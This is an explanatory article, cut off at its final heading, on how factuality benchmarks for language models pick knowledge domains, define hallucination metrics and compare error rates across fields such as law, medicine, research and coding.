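# Choosing which knowledge domains a factuality evaluation must cover

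## What does a factuality evaluation measure, and what counts as a domain?

A language model is a computer program that generates text in response to a prompt. Much of that text consists of factual claims, and a factuality evaluation measures how often those claims are false. An evaluator asks the model a set of questions, compares each response with a reference (an answer or a source the evaluator takes to be true) and reports a rate. Researchers call a reusable evaluation of this kind a benchmark, and each question, together with its scoring rule, an item.

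A factuality evaluation can't ask about everything, so its designer has to choose which fields of knowledge to include, such as law, health or history, and decide how many questions each field gets and how much it counts towards the overall score. A model that knows a lot of history and little law will score higher if more of the questions are about history and fewer are about law.

### Grading a short answer

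AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, includes a question about the higher heating value of coal coke, a measure of the energy the fuel releases when burned. The answer must be in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. The model has no search tool or documents to consult (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It is instructed to give only the answer, and to admit when it does not know, since that is better than a wrong answer. A second language model, the grader, then receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and assigns one of four grades.

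| Grade | Rule | Response to the coal coke question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the reference answer or is equivalent to it | 24.8 |
| Partly correct | Accurate and nearly complete, but at the wrong level of detail | 25 |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference or differs from it in meaning | 28.0 |
| Not attempted | Gives no answer, or states that the model does not know or needs more context | "I'm not certain" |

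The last grade records an abstention. The scheme extends an earlier one from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. SimpleQA has no grade for partly correct answers. A response that leaves out part of the reference answer but contradicts none of it counts as not attempted. *Cortex* (2026) reuses the SimpleQA questions, but its grading instructions class an incomplete answer as incorrect. So two evaluators can test the same model on the same questions and publish different error rates.

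Numeric answers are similarly hard to grade. One SimpleQA question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the reference answer is 8,282. A model answered 8,333, and the original grader marked it incorrect. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of the questions, added an acceptable range of 8,199 to 8,365, and the same response was then marked correct.

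The reference can be wrong too. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of their questions, looked into the mismatches, and estimated that about 3% of the items were faulty. A measured error rate of 3% on such a test may therefore mean no actual errors. Some of the faulty questions were ambiguous, some had more than one right answer, and some had answers on which reputable sources disagreed.

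### Grading a long answer

People often want several paragraphs from a model, and a single grade for a response that long is not very informative. The usual solution is to split the response into separate claims and check each one. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) did this for conversations that began with questions such as how survival analysis (the statistics of time until an event) handles incomplete observations. The models were instructed to cite sources for their factual claims.

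In their procedure, a language model first extracts the checkable claims from the response, each with the source cited for it. A trial on ten responses produced about 120 claims, or twelve per response; for the main results, the researchers sampled up to five from each. Another model writes search queries, reviews the results and searches again if the evidence is insufficient, for at most five rounds. The software then downloads web pages and PDFs in full and selects the most relevant passages. Finally, a judging model checks whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as hallucinated.

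In one of their examples, a response cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but said its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The question writers had to avoid answers that change over time, so the response misdescribed the paper's content. A reader who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the error.

The resulting rate is

- **hallucination rate (claims)** = hallucinated claims / verifiable claims extracted.

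If the judge rejects two of the five claims sampled from the survival analysis answer, the rate for that answer is 40%. The judge is imperfect. On those same ten responses, it agreed with the consensus of two human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether sources supported claims, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

For programming questions, Fan and colleagues judged whole responses rather than individual claims, because a function that looks invented may be one that the response defined a few lines earlier. They flagged a response if it contained any nonexistent package, import or function call. The choice of unit can greatly change the result. If each response makes twelve claims, and each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, then on average 5% of claims are false, but 46% of responses contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.95¹²). The average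 that Fan and colleagues report for each model, such as 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on, combines three percentages of claims with one percentage of responses. It can be used to rank models, but it is neither a percentage of claims nor a percentage of responses.

Short questions take far less work to grade, so most large benchmarks use them. Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones.

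### Accuracy, error rate and hallucination rate

Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstained answers. Then, with the definitions of Jackson and colleagues for every line but the error rate:

- **accuracy** = c / (c + p + i + a)
- **error rate** (of all questions) = i / (c + p + i + a)
- **hallucination rate** = i / (p + i + a)
- **index** = 100(c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

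The index runs from −100 to 100, and a score of zero means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those on which it abstained.

Take two invented models, each with 100 questions. Model A answers nearly everything, and Model B abstains a lot.

| | Model A | Model B |
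|---|---|---|
| Correct (c) | 70 | 40 |
| Partly correct (p) | 2 | 2 |
| Incorrect (i) | 24 | 12 |
| Abstained (a) | 4 | 46 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 40% |
| Error rate, all questions | 24% | 12% |
| Hallucination rate | 24/30 = 80% | 12/60 = 20% |
| Index | 46 | 28 |
| Incorrect, as a share of answers given | 24/96 = 25% | 12/54 = 22% |

Model A has both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate because the hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions it failed to get right. There were 30 of these, and it gave a wrong answer to 24 of them, or 80%. A model with 95 correct answers, four wrong ones and one abstention would have the same hallucination rate, although only four of its 100 responses would be false.

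Real models show this pattern. Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the best accuracy in their 2025 tests, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but abstained more readily and had the highest index score, 4.8. Scores have risen a great deal since then. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% accuracy and an index score of 67 (the index is now called "net score"). Those two figures imply about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of around 57%. Someone who saw only the hallucination rate would think the most accurate model on the leaderboard was unreliable.

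*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines "hallucination rate" differently from AA-Omniscience, dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not refuse to answer. The bottom row of the table uses this definition. It puts Models A and B close together, at 25% and 22%, while the AA-Omniscience formula puts them 60 points apart.

Bang and colleagues also argue that "hallucination" should mean output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it received, while factuality concerns agreement with the world. Suppose a model whose training data end in 2023 names the Tokyo games as the latest Summer Olympics. The statement is false, but they would not call it a hallucination because it matches what the model learned. The distinction matters to a developer looking for the cause of an error. Either way, the answer misinforms anyone who relies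 on it, and a factuality evaluation counts the error because it checks statements against an outside reference.

The index also contains a value judgement, because it adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. A model gains on average by answering whenever its probability of being right is above one half. If the penalty for a wrong answer is *k* points, the threshold becomes *k*/(1 + *k*). Wei and colleagues discuss a penalty of nine, which makes answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence. That penalty seems better suited to drug doses than to film trivia. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that, with a penalty of one, a model that refused every question would score zero and would have come fourth among the 36 models they tested.

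### Domain, task, rarity, language and format

From here on, a domain means a field of knowledge defined by its subject, such as law, health, music or civil engineering. Questions also differ in task, rarity of the fact, language and format, and these differences are easily mistaken for differences of subject. For example, a question about the right dose of a medicine belongs to the health domain however these vary. The task can be to answer from memory, look the dose up, summarize a leaflet or cite a guideline. The medicine can be a common painkiller or a treatment for a disease with a few hundred patients, whose dose is a rarer fact. The question can be in English or Portuguese, and its format can be multiple choice, a single number or an essay.

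The task alone can change a score greatly. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) divides its tests by task: answering from memory, with a search engine, from a supplied document and about an image. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search, but the two tests used different questions, so the gap is not purely an effect of the task. Haas and colleagues provide a better comparison because they used the same questions with and without tools. Without tools, the best model they tested scored 55.6 out of 100 on SimpleQA Verified, on a measure that combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. With tools, performance was nearly perfect.

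Rarity is harder to observe, since outsiders seldom know what a model's training data contain. As a proxy, Bang and colleagues rank Wikipedia pages by how central each is in the network of links. They then divide the ranked pages into ten groups and draw 500 pages from each to write questions from. An evaluator can do this within any subject, so rarity is a separate property from subject.

Every AA-Omniscience question is in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation. A high score in law on such a test is poor evidence that a model will correctly answer questions about Brazilian law, and poorer still if the questions are in Portuguese.

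Even within a single test, answer format and question type can affect a model's score on a topic. In SimpleQA, 32.8% of the answers are dates, so a model that is bad at dates will score worse on topics that have many of them. HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question exam written to be very hard, is half reasoning questions and half knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 got 78% of the reasoning questions right and 58% of the knowledge questions. A subject could therefore look easier than others just because it has more reasoning questions.

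Ordinary phrases can combine a task with a subject, as "citations in engineering" does. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model has a 40% error rate on citations in engineering and 10% on medical facts. To tell whether the model is weak in engineering or bad at citing, the evaluator also needs its error rates on plain engineering facts and medical citations. If those are 12% and 38%, the change of subject accounts for 2 points of the 30-point gap and the change of task for 28, so the main problem is that the model is bad at citing in both fields.

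Published benchmarks do this too. The four "task domains" of Fan and colleagues are legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding. Medical guidelines combine a subject with a type of document. The research questions come from the abstracts of scientific papers, so that domain is defined by its source and could cover many subjects. Coding is an activity and has its own scoring rule. When a model does worse in one of these domains than in another, the subject is only one possible reason.

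### A sample of questions and a field of knowledge

Even when the subject is cleanly separated, people read more into a result than the evaluator computed, taking it to mean "this model knows law" or simply "this model is factual". The original AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, or about 143 per topic on average. The topics fell within six domains, which Artificial Analysis picked largely for their economic importance. Only a tenth of the questions were public, about 14 per topic, and Jackson and colleagues warn that results from this public portion are unreliable for single domains or topics. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

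The questions are not a random sample of the field either. SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models got wrong. For their test of memory, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five other models had all missed. This filtering helps distinguish strong models, but it also means that a 40% error rate on the test does not predict a 40% error rate in use. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience by removing questions that had become too easy or were already public and adding new ones. The same models scored two points lower on average on the revised test.

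Topic labels can hide a narrow sample. Haas and colleagues found that 119 of SimpleQA's questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that had learned one good list of these towns and their founding dates would score higher on whatever topic includes those questions, without understanding geography or history any better.

A claim such as "85% accurate in law" therefore needs a statement of which legal questions it covers (the target population, in test theory) and some reason to think that the test's questions represent them. Adding more questions does not supply that reason. A thousand questions on American contract law would give a precise figure for American contract law, but a tenant in Lyon could not use it to judge how accurately the model answers a question about a lease.

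## How do existing benchmarks choose their domains?

Designers of factuality benchmarks have no common list of fields. Some choose the fields that pay the most wages, some the fields where a mistake could do serious harm, and others topics where software can check the answers. The resulting tests have little in common. One contains questions about case law and medical guidelines and another contains questions about prime numbers and the education of US senators, though the designers of both publish hallucination rates.

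The table compares nine benchmarks, the oldest of which is TruthfulQA (2022). Three recent ones choose their domains by quite different rules. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) uses nine tasks for which an automatic checker could be built. *OmniBench* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from questions that people had posted online in Chinese. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) draws random entries from a public database.

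| Benchmark | Selection rule | Domains | Items | Stated justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Economic weight | Business; humanities and social sciences; health; law; software engineering; science, engineering and mathematics | 6,000 at launch, on 42 topics | 44% of US wages, growing use of AI, need for precise facts |
| HALLUHARD | Stakes | Legal cases; research questions; medical guidelines; coding | 950 opening questions | Niche facts are common in these fields and errors are costly |
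| HALOGEN | Ease of checking (implied) | Nine tasks, such as writing code, summaries and biographies | 10,923 | None for the list as a whole |
| OmniBench | User demand | 16 domains, including digital technology and arts and entertainment | 1,267, in 86 sub-domains | An analysis of 60,000 user questions |
| KGHaluBench | Random draw from a knowledge graph | None by subject; a balance of entity types, such as humans, businesses and paintings | 150 new questions per run | Fixed question sets are too narrow |
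| SimpleQA | Writers' choice | Topics including science and technology, art, geography, music and sports | 4,326 | Criteria for each question, not for the mix of topics |
| SimpleQA Verified | Rebalancing | SimpleQA's topics, in more even shares | 1,000 | SimpleQA had too much science and technology and many near-duplicates |
| TruthfulQA | Known misconceptions | Whatever fields the misconceptions concern | 817 | Models may repeat false beliefs |
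| FACTS suite | Task | Images; memory; search; supplied documents | 1,522; 2,104; 1,884; 860 public, plus a private set | A model can be good at one task and bad at another |

### Economic weight

Artificial Analysis wanted AA-Omniscience to cover knowledge that people use at work rather than trivia. Jackson and colleagues give three reasons for its six domains. Together they accounted for 44% of US wages in 2024, according to government statistics. People who work in these domains increasingly use language models. Their work also depends on getting facts exactly right, unlike purely physical or repetitive work.

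The wage figure is the most concrete of these reasons, but a field's share of wages is a poor guide to how many factual questions people have about it. People usually don't earn anything by looking up a recipe, a football result or the rules for appealing a parking fine, so a list based on wages gives these questions no weight. The list also omits the fields that account for the other 56% of wages, including nine of the 20 largest by income.

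Jackson and colleagues used wages to choose the domains but not to weight them. Every question counts equally in their index, so a domain with twice as many questions has twice the influence on the overall score, whatever its total wages.

The method of writing questions narrowed the domains further. A program built on GPT-5 read authoritative sources, such as official documentation, and turned facts in them into questions with one short, exact answer. It then revised or discarded ambiguous questions. For example, it discarded a question about how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at full capacity if the price were 70 cents a pound. Much of what clients pay lawyers for, such as an opinion on how a court is likely to rule, has no short, exact answer either, so it can't appear in the law domain. Fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information that first became public in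 2025, even though the program favoured up-to-date sources.

### Stakes

Fan and colleagues chose the four domains of HALLUHARD because rarely documented facts are common in them and errors can be costly. They don't measure the stakes, or explain why they left out other risky fields such as finance or aviation. What went into each domain depended largely on the material available:

- For legal cases, they took 200 questions from an existing set for testing legal research tools, choosing types that call for open-ended answers. A language model wrote another 50 based on past California bar exams, and a law student reviewed them.
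- For research questions, GPT-5-mini worked from abstracts, half of them from papers with between 5 and 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000.
- For medical guidelines, GPT-5-mini wrote exam-style questions from published guidelines, such as those of NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England.
- For coding, they followed an earlier study of invented software packages and used four programming languages: Python, Scala, R and Elixir.

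Fan and colleagues used only published guidelines for medicine so that a judge could check each claim against a source. The resulting questions differ from what most people would call high-stakes medical questions. In one example, the model has to discuss how protein kinase inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs, work and what they typically target. A patient is more likely to ask whether a symptom needs urgent attention, and a wrong answer could do harm within hours.

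To save money, Fan and colleagues also based their published scores on only 100 of the 250 questions in each of law, research and medicine, but used all 200 in coding. Coding therefore supplied 40% of the conversations, but it counts for only a quarter of the overall score because they average the rates for the four domains.

Voting is a high-stakes field that isn't on their list. In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) describe documented cases in which models gave wrong dates for early voting, which could cause a voter to miss the chance to vote. Norman, Rivera and Hughes wrote 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnoses. One is whether people in California can register on election day.

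Their main argument is that experts have to help choose the content from the start, because people outside a field don't know which parts of it are worth testing. For voting, a political consultant with a doctorate in political science helped write both the questions and the answers. For medicine, the researchers wrote the questions from public material, and a physician supplied the plausible diagnoses. By their standard, the expert review in HALLUHARD came too late, after the questions had been written. Two fields with one expert each are thin evidence for a general rule, but the reasoning is sound, because a reviewer can correct a bad question more easily than notice that an important one is missing.

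### Ease of checking

HALOGEN covers a much wider range of writing than HALLUHARD. Ravichander and colleagues define a hallucination as a claim by a model that contradicts established knowledge or the text the model received. They check each piece of a response against a single source of truth for the task. When a model writes Python code, for example, a program looks up each imported package in the official package index. When a model lists scientific references, the program searches for each title in Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers.

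They call the nine settings domains, but most are tasks:

| Task | Prompts | What checks the output |
|---|---|---|
| Importing Python packages | 1,085 | The official package index |
| Finding scientific references | 1,780 | Semantic Scholar |
| Summarizing news articles | 1,278 | A language model that compares the summary with the article |
| Simplifying a text | 1,000 | A language model that compares the two versions |
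| Writing biographies | 682 | FActScore, an existing claim-checking tool |
| Describing meetings that never happened | 1,500 | A language model that looks for a denial |
| Listing more things than exist | 1,084 | A program with the full list |
| Answering yes or no, with reasons | 1,500 | A program with the answers |
| Counting things and listing them | 1,014 | A program with the full list |

Ravichander and colleagues explain that some of the tasks matter because invented package names can create a security risk and invented references can make a false claim look scientific. They also say they left out creative and subjective writing, but they don't explain why they chose these nine tasks. Their design requires an automatic checker for each task, so in practice they seem to have chosen tasks that are easy to check.

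This leads to an odd choice of subjects. The task labelled "historical events" uses 400 well-known people, paired so that their lifetimes don't overlap. A model might be asked to describe a meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. The right response is to say that they never met, which a model could do knowing only historical figures' birth and death dates.

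The yes-or-no questions cover prime numbers, the education of US senators and flight connections. The right answer is always "yes" for the prime numbers and always "no" for the other two subjects. A model that gave those fixed answers would get a perfect score without using any facts about the subjects.

Two sources in biology and medicine supply 48% of the references task. Ravichander and colleagues took 800 claims from a biological database and 62 from a collection of false claims about COVID-19. All the claims are false or misleading. The checker only tests whether a cited paper exists, so a model that cited a real but irrelevant paper would pass.

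The checkers vary in quality. Looking up a package name in the official list of Python packages is close to an exact test. For the meetings that never happened, the judging model's labels differed from the researchers' on 17 of 100 sampled responses. Whole areas of knowledge outside these tasks, such as the correct interpretation of a lease, have no official list to check against.

### User demand

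An evaluator can look at what people ask instead of guessing which fields matter. Wang and colleagues analysed 60,000 real user questions and sorted them into 16 domains and 86 sub-domains. They also classified questions by purpose, from looking up a fact to exploring a new idea.

OmniBench has 1,267 questions, or about 15 per sub-domain. About 79% are open-ended questions that people posted on websites and apps such as Baidu, a search engine, and Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Language models generated the rest from news stories, policy documents and reference articles. Some of these need several steps, such as finding who directed a television series and then which of the director's films came out in 2004.

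Wang and colleagues included only some of the questions people asked in the benchmark. They removed requests for code and creative writing, questions that raised security risks, and questions without a clear subject or purpose. Three language models then assigned each remaining question to a sub-domain, and the question stayed only if at least two agreed. This probably removed more questions that span two fields, such as whether an employer can ask for a medical record, than questions that clearly belong to one.

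Posts on public websites are also an imperfect record of what people ask a chatbot. Someone who posts on Zhihu wants an answer from other people, perhaps someone who has been in the same situation. A model's developer can get a better record by sampling conversations with its own product, but outsiders rarely have access to those conversations.

An evaluator interested in factuality should ignore OmniBench's overall score, because factuality is only one of the seven qualities it covers. With extended reasoning and web search switched on, DeepSeek had the highest overall score, at 86.7, while Perplexity scored 65.4. But on factuality alone, Perplexity scored 74.5 and DeepSeek 68.9.

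The memory test in the FACTS suite uses questions that interested users, but its mix of subjects no longer matches the mix that users asked about. Cheng and colleagues first collected questions that reflected the interests of many users. Popular topics were too easy, so they chose the least frequent topics among the eligible questions. They also required Wikipedia to contain the answer, because they assumed that every model's training data include Wikipedia. The questions that passed the difficulty filter cover, for example, the boiling point of triphosgene, a chemical reagent, and the name of the harmonica player on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*.

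### Random draws from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between entities. For instance, the entry for the actor Robin Williams has a link labelled "place of birth" to the entry for a city. Robertson and colleagues used Wikidata, a free knowledge graph that had about 118 million entities in August 2025. Random selection from a source this large may not remove the need to choose domains.

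The software requests a random batch of entities and removes any whose type isn't on a list of accepted types. It puts rarer types, such as paintings, ahead of common ones, such as humans, because the common types would otherwise crowd out the rest. It then takes the first entity that has at least three usable facts and a full set of popularity statistics, such as page views and the length of its Wikipedia page. Finally, it fills in a template. For Robin Williams, the model has to write an overview of around 200 words that includes his occupation, place of birth and children.

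Robertson and colleagues gave each model ten runs of 150 questions, with three facts to check per question, for up to 4,500 facts. The questions change from run to run, so a developer can't train a model on a leaked copy of the test. This makes some runs harder than others, so the researchers adjust the scores for estimated difficulty.

They aim to balance types of entity rather than subjects. The type "human", for example, includes judges, chemists and footballers. A question built from a chemist's occupation, birthplace and children tests biography rather than chemistry. The template also excludes knowledge that isn't a property of a named thing, such as how to file a tax return or when to use one statistical test instead of another.

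A random draw also reproduces the gaps in its source. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that Wikidata covers topics, cultures and languages unevenly, with too few entities from outside the English-speaking world. The software makes this worse by skipping any entity that is missing even one of the required popularity statistics. More runs would make the results more precise but wouldn't fill these gaps.

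### Question writers and later rebalancing

SimpleQA had no such machinery. Bang and colleagues list the criteria for its questions, such as a single answer and evidence to support it. None of the criteria concerns the subject, so the mix of topics depended on what the writers happened to choose. (Bang and colleagues say that language models generated the questions, but Haas and colleagues attribute them to human raters, whose habits would explain the repetition.)

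Question writers working to a quota have good reason to reuse a source that has already produced one acceptable question. In SimpleQA, Haas and colleagues found 119 questions about Colombian municipalities, eight about the codes of regional transport offices in India, and seven about *South Park* episodes. They also found too many questions on science and technology. They tried to fix these problems by cutting the set down in stages to create SimpleQA Verified.

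| Step | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | – | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source document | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 224 | 2,871 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 207 | 2,664 |
| Respect publishers' limits on AI use | 809 | 1,855 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 637 | 1,218 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 101 | 1,117 |
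| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 44 | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that every leading model got right | 73 | 1,000 |

Balancing the topics was only a secondary goal of the step that did it. The main goal was to even out the types of answer, because so many answers in the original set were dates.

Publishers' restrictions on AI companies removed more questions than balancing the topics did. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies not to use their pages, and Haas and colleagues dropped every question whose sources included a site that did so. Their reason was good but unrelated to which knowledge matters. If sports sites restrict AI companies more often than museums do, this step removes a larger share of the sports questions than of the art questions. Later balancing can even out the number of questions per topic, but it can't restore the dropped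 questions.

Haas and colleagues also selected for difficulty. When they had to choose among several questions on a topic, they favoured those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. Removing faulty questions had made the test easier, and favouring hard ones roughly offset this, so the average score across models hardly changed. But on their combined measure of accuracy, Claude Opus 4 scored 4.0 points lower on the new set than on the original, and o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. These shifts reflect all the changes to the question set, so they don't isolate the effect of topic balance.

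Haas and colleagues wanted the questions to represent topics that users might ask about, but they don't compare their final mix with any record of what users do ask. Spreading questions more evenly across topics stops one writer's interests from dominating, but giving sport and science similar numbers of questions is as much a decision about their importance as giving them different numbers.

### Known misconceptions

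TruthfulQA starts from errors that people make. Robertson and colleagues describe its questions as replicating false beliefs and misconceptions. A language model learns from human writing, so it may pick up popular mistakes, and a test like this can detect them.

A benchmark that draws its questions from common misconceptions covers a field only to the extent that people hold mistaken beliefs about it. Few people have any belief about the heating value of coal coke, so a model could be wrong about a great deal of engineering and still do well. In fields full of popular myths, such a test tends to overstate how often a model is wrong. A high error rate on questions about diet myths would show that a model repeats those myths, but not how often it is wrong about nutrition in general.

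TruthfulQA is no longer very useful for comparing leading models. Haas and colleagues group it with older benchmarks on which these models now score too high to be told apart. But its questions are also used in HALOGEN. Ravichander and colleagues turned the 817 questions into false claims for the references task, and they make up 46% of that task's prompts.

### Dividing by task instead of subject

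Cheng and colleagues divided Google's FACTS suite by task because a model that summarizes documents well may be poor at recalling facts, and vice versa. In their December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% with documents and 30.7% from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% with documents and 57.1% from memory. If they had divided the suite only by subject, the averages would have hidden this difference.

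The overall FACTS score is the unweighted average of the four task scores, so each task counts for a quarter regardless of its size. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), 3,513 of the questions are public. The image test has 1,522 questions, the fewest of the three tests whose full size is known, and the memory test has 2,104, so each image question affects the overall score about 1.4 times as much as each memory question.

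This score doesn't take subject into account, though Cheng and colleagues publish the mix of subjects in the tests. How that mix came about varies by test. In the search test, people wrote 328 of the 1,884 questions. Software generated the other 83% from Wikipedia and Google's knowledge graph, so their subjects depend on what those two sources contain. One generated question requires adding the birth years of three Olympic boxers.

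For the document test, people wrote requests about texts from business fields, including finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. They were told to avoid anything that needed expert knowledge, so a good result on the medical documents is much stronger evidence of careful reading than of medical knowledge.

Questions under the same domain label can test different skills, as the ones on law do. A sample question in the grading instructions for AA-Omniscience asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in a 1963 case from Arkansas, so a model needs to remember a detail of that case. A question in HALLUHARD describes a mechanic on trial for assault and asks whether a witness may testify about the mechanic's travel plans, which requires applying a rule of evidence. A question in FACTS comes with a few pages of text about federal marijuana prosecutions and asks what the First Circuit, a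 US appeals court, concluded, so the model needs to find the relevant passage. A law firm that wants a model to summarize judgments would learn more from the FACTS question than from the other two.

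## How much do error rates differ between fields?

Published error rates for different fields can be more than 80 percentage points apart. Most of these comparisons also change other things, such as the task, question difficulty or scoring rule. In the clearest comparison, which kept the task the same, the gap between the best and worst fields was about 24 points.

### The same task in four fields

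In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten language models for scholarly references in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedical research, and natural language processing (NLP) and AI. Each field had about 25 topics, such as the fire resistance of composite beams. Apart from the topic, the requests were worded the same way in every field. The models had no search tool, and most of them were smaller, cheaper models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

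Software looked up each reference in three databases of scholarly papers and scored the best match from 0 to 100. The title counted for 60% of the score, and the authors and year for 20% each. Naser counted any reference that scored below 80 as hallucinated, which was 41.7% of the 69,557 references.

| Field | Hallucinated, by the audit's rule | Estimate if near-matches count as real |
|---|---|---|
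| NLP and AI | 26.6% | 11% |
| Biomedical research | 39.4% | 16% |
| Climate and environmental science | 41.8% | 17% |
| Structural engineering | 50.1% | 21% |

Under this strict rule, 58.3% of the references that failed scored between 65 and 79, and most of these seem to be real papers with a mistake in the details. A model with web search checked 75 references from this range and found that 71 were real. Counting the whole range as real would cut the overall failure rate from 41.7% to about 17%.

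Naser doesn't break down the near-matches by field, so the last column assumes they make up the same share of failures in each field. On that assumption, the gap between the top and bottom rows shrinks from 23.5 points to about 10, but structural engineering still has nearly twice the rate of NLP and AI. The true gap would be smaller still if the databases cover engineering papers less completely than AI papers.

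The audit measures the strength of the link between field and hallucination with Cramér's V, a number from 0 to 1. V is zero if every field has the same rate. It is 1 if the field settles the outcome completely, so that some fields have only real references and the others only hallucinated ones. The calculation starts from a statistic called chi-squared (χ²), which grows as the counts in each field move away from what one would expect if every field had the overall rate. When there are only two outcomes, as here, the formula is

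- **V** = √(χ² / n) = √(2,603.5 / 69,557) = 0.193

where *n* is the number of references. Squaring V gives 0.037, so the field accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether a reference is hallucinated. That sounds negligible, but it reflects how hard it is to predict the outcome for any single reference. Someone who asks for 20 references would get about five hallucinated ones in NLP and AI and about ten in structural engineering. The choice of model matters slightly more than the field (V = 0.236), with rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

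Naser also found that models hallucinated 74.1% of references when the prompt asked for recent papers and 55.0% when it asked for foundational ones. Naser reports a V of 0.115 for this difference in framing and concludes from this that field matters more than framing.

That conclusion is doubtful. Both framing rates are well above the overall rate of 41.7%, so the comparison must leave out many references with a lower rate, probably those that models picked from a supplied list of papers in another part of the experiment. Yet a V of 0.115 results only from dividing by all 69,557 references, including the ones left out. The two rates imply a V of about 0.20 if the two framings produced similar numbers of references. Whether the prompt asks for recent or foundational papers therefore seems to matter about as much as the field. The rates by field also appear to include the references picked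 from lists, so they probably understate how often models get references wrong from memory.

The rates by field are less certain than the large number of references suggests, because the references come from only about 100 topics, and those on the same topic are likely to be right or wrong together. A different set of 25 engineering topics could give a noticeably different rate. *GhostCite* (2026) is much broader, with 375,440 references from 13 models in 40 fields, and describes hallucinated references as widespread across models and fields.

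### Law, research, medicine and coding

HALLUHARD covers more varied subjects than the reference audit, but its questions also differ in other ways. Fan and colleagues asked the model under test an opening question and had another language model write two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three responses. For each model, they judged up to 1,500 claims each in law, research and medicine, and 600 whole responses in coding. The table shows the hallucination rates for some of the models.

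| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
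| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% |
| Kimi-K2 with reasoning | 70.0% | 93.5% | 95.0% | 61.8% |

In all 15 configurations without web search, error rates were higher in research and medicine than in law and coding. The gap between research and law ranged from 20 points for GPT-5-nano to 42 points for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Research and medicine had similar rates, with medicine higher in eight configurations and research higher in seven. Web search almost eliminated the differences between fields for Claude Opus 4.5, but not for GPT-5.2.

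The 75.3% error rate in research can include true claims, because a claim fails if the source cited for it doesn't support it. The judge can also penalize trivial citation errors, and it once rejected a real journal article because the model gave the last page as 644 instead of 645. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, 28.1% of the research claims had a faulty reference. The judge found the content of 73.8% unsupported, including every claim with a faulty reference.

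The questions also differ in how obscure their subjects are. Some of the legal questions are bar exam questions about general rules, while half the research questions come from papers with at most 30 citations. A model could do worse on the research questions because the facts are rarer, whatever the field.

Fan and colleagues compared fields using 350 short questions about the arts, geography, history, research and science. Some concerned obscure facts, such as the dimensions of a little-known artwork, and others concerned things that don't exist, such as an invented mountain. They concluded that hallucination did not seem to depend on the domain. But they had only 50 questions in each category, so the difference between any two categories has a margin of error of up to about 20 points, and they could easily have missed a real gap of ten points.

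### Topics in real conversations

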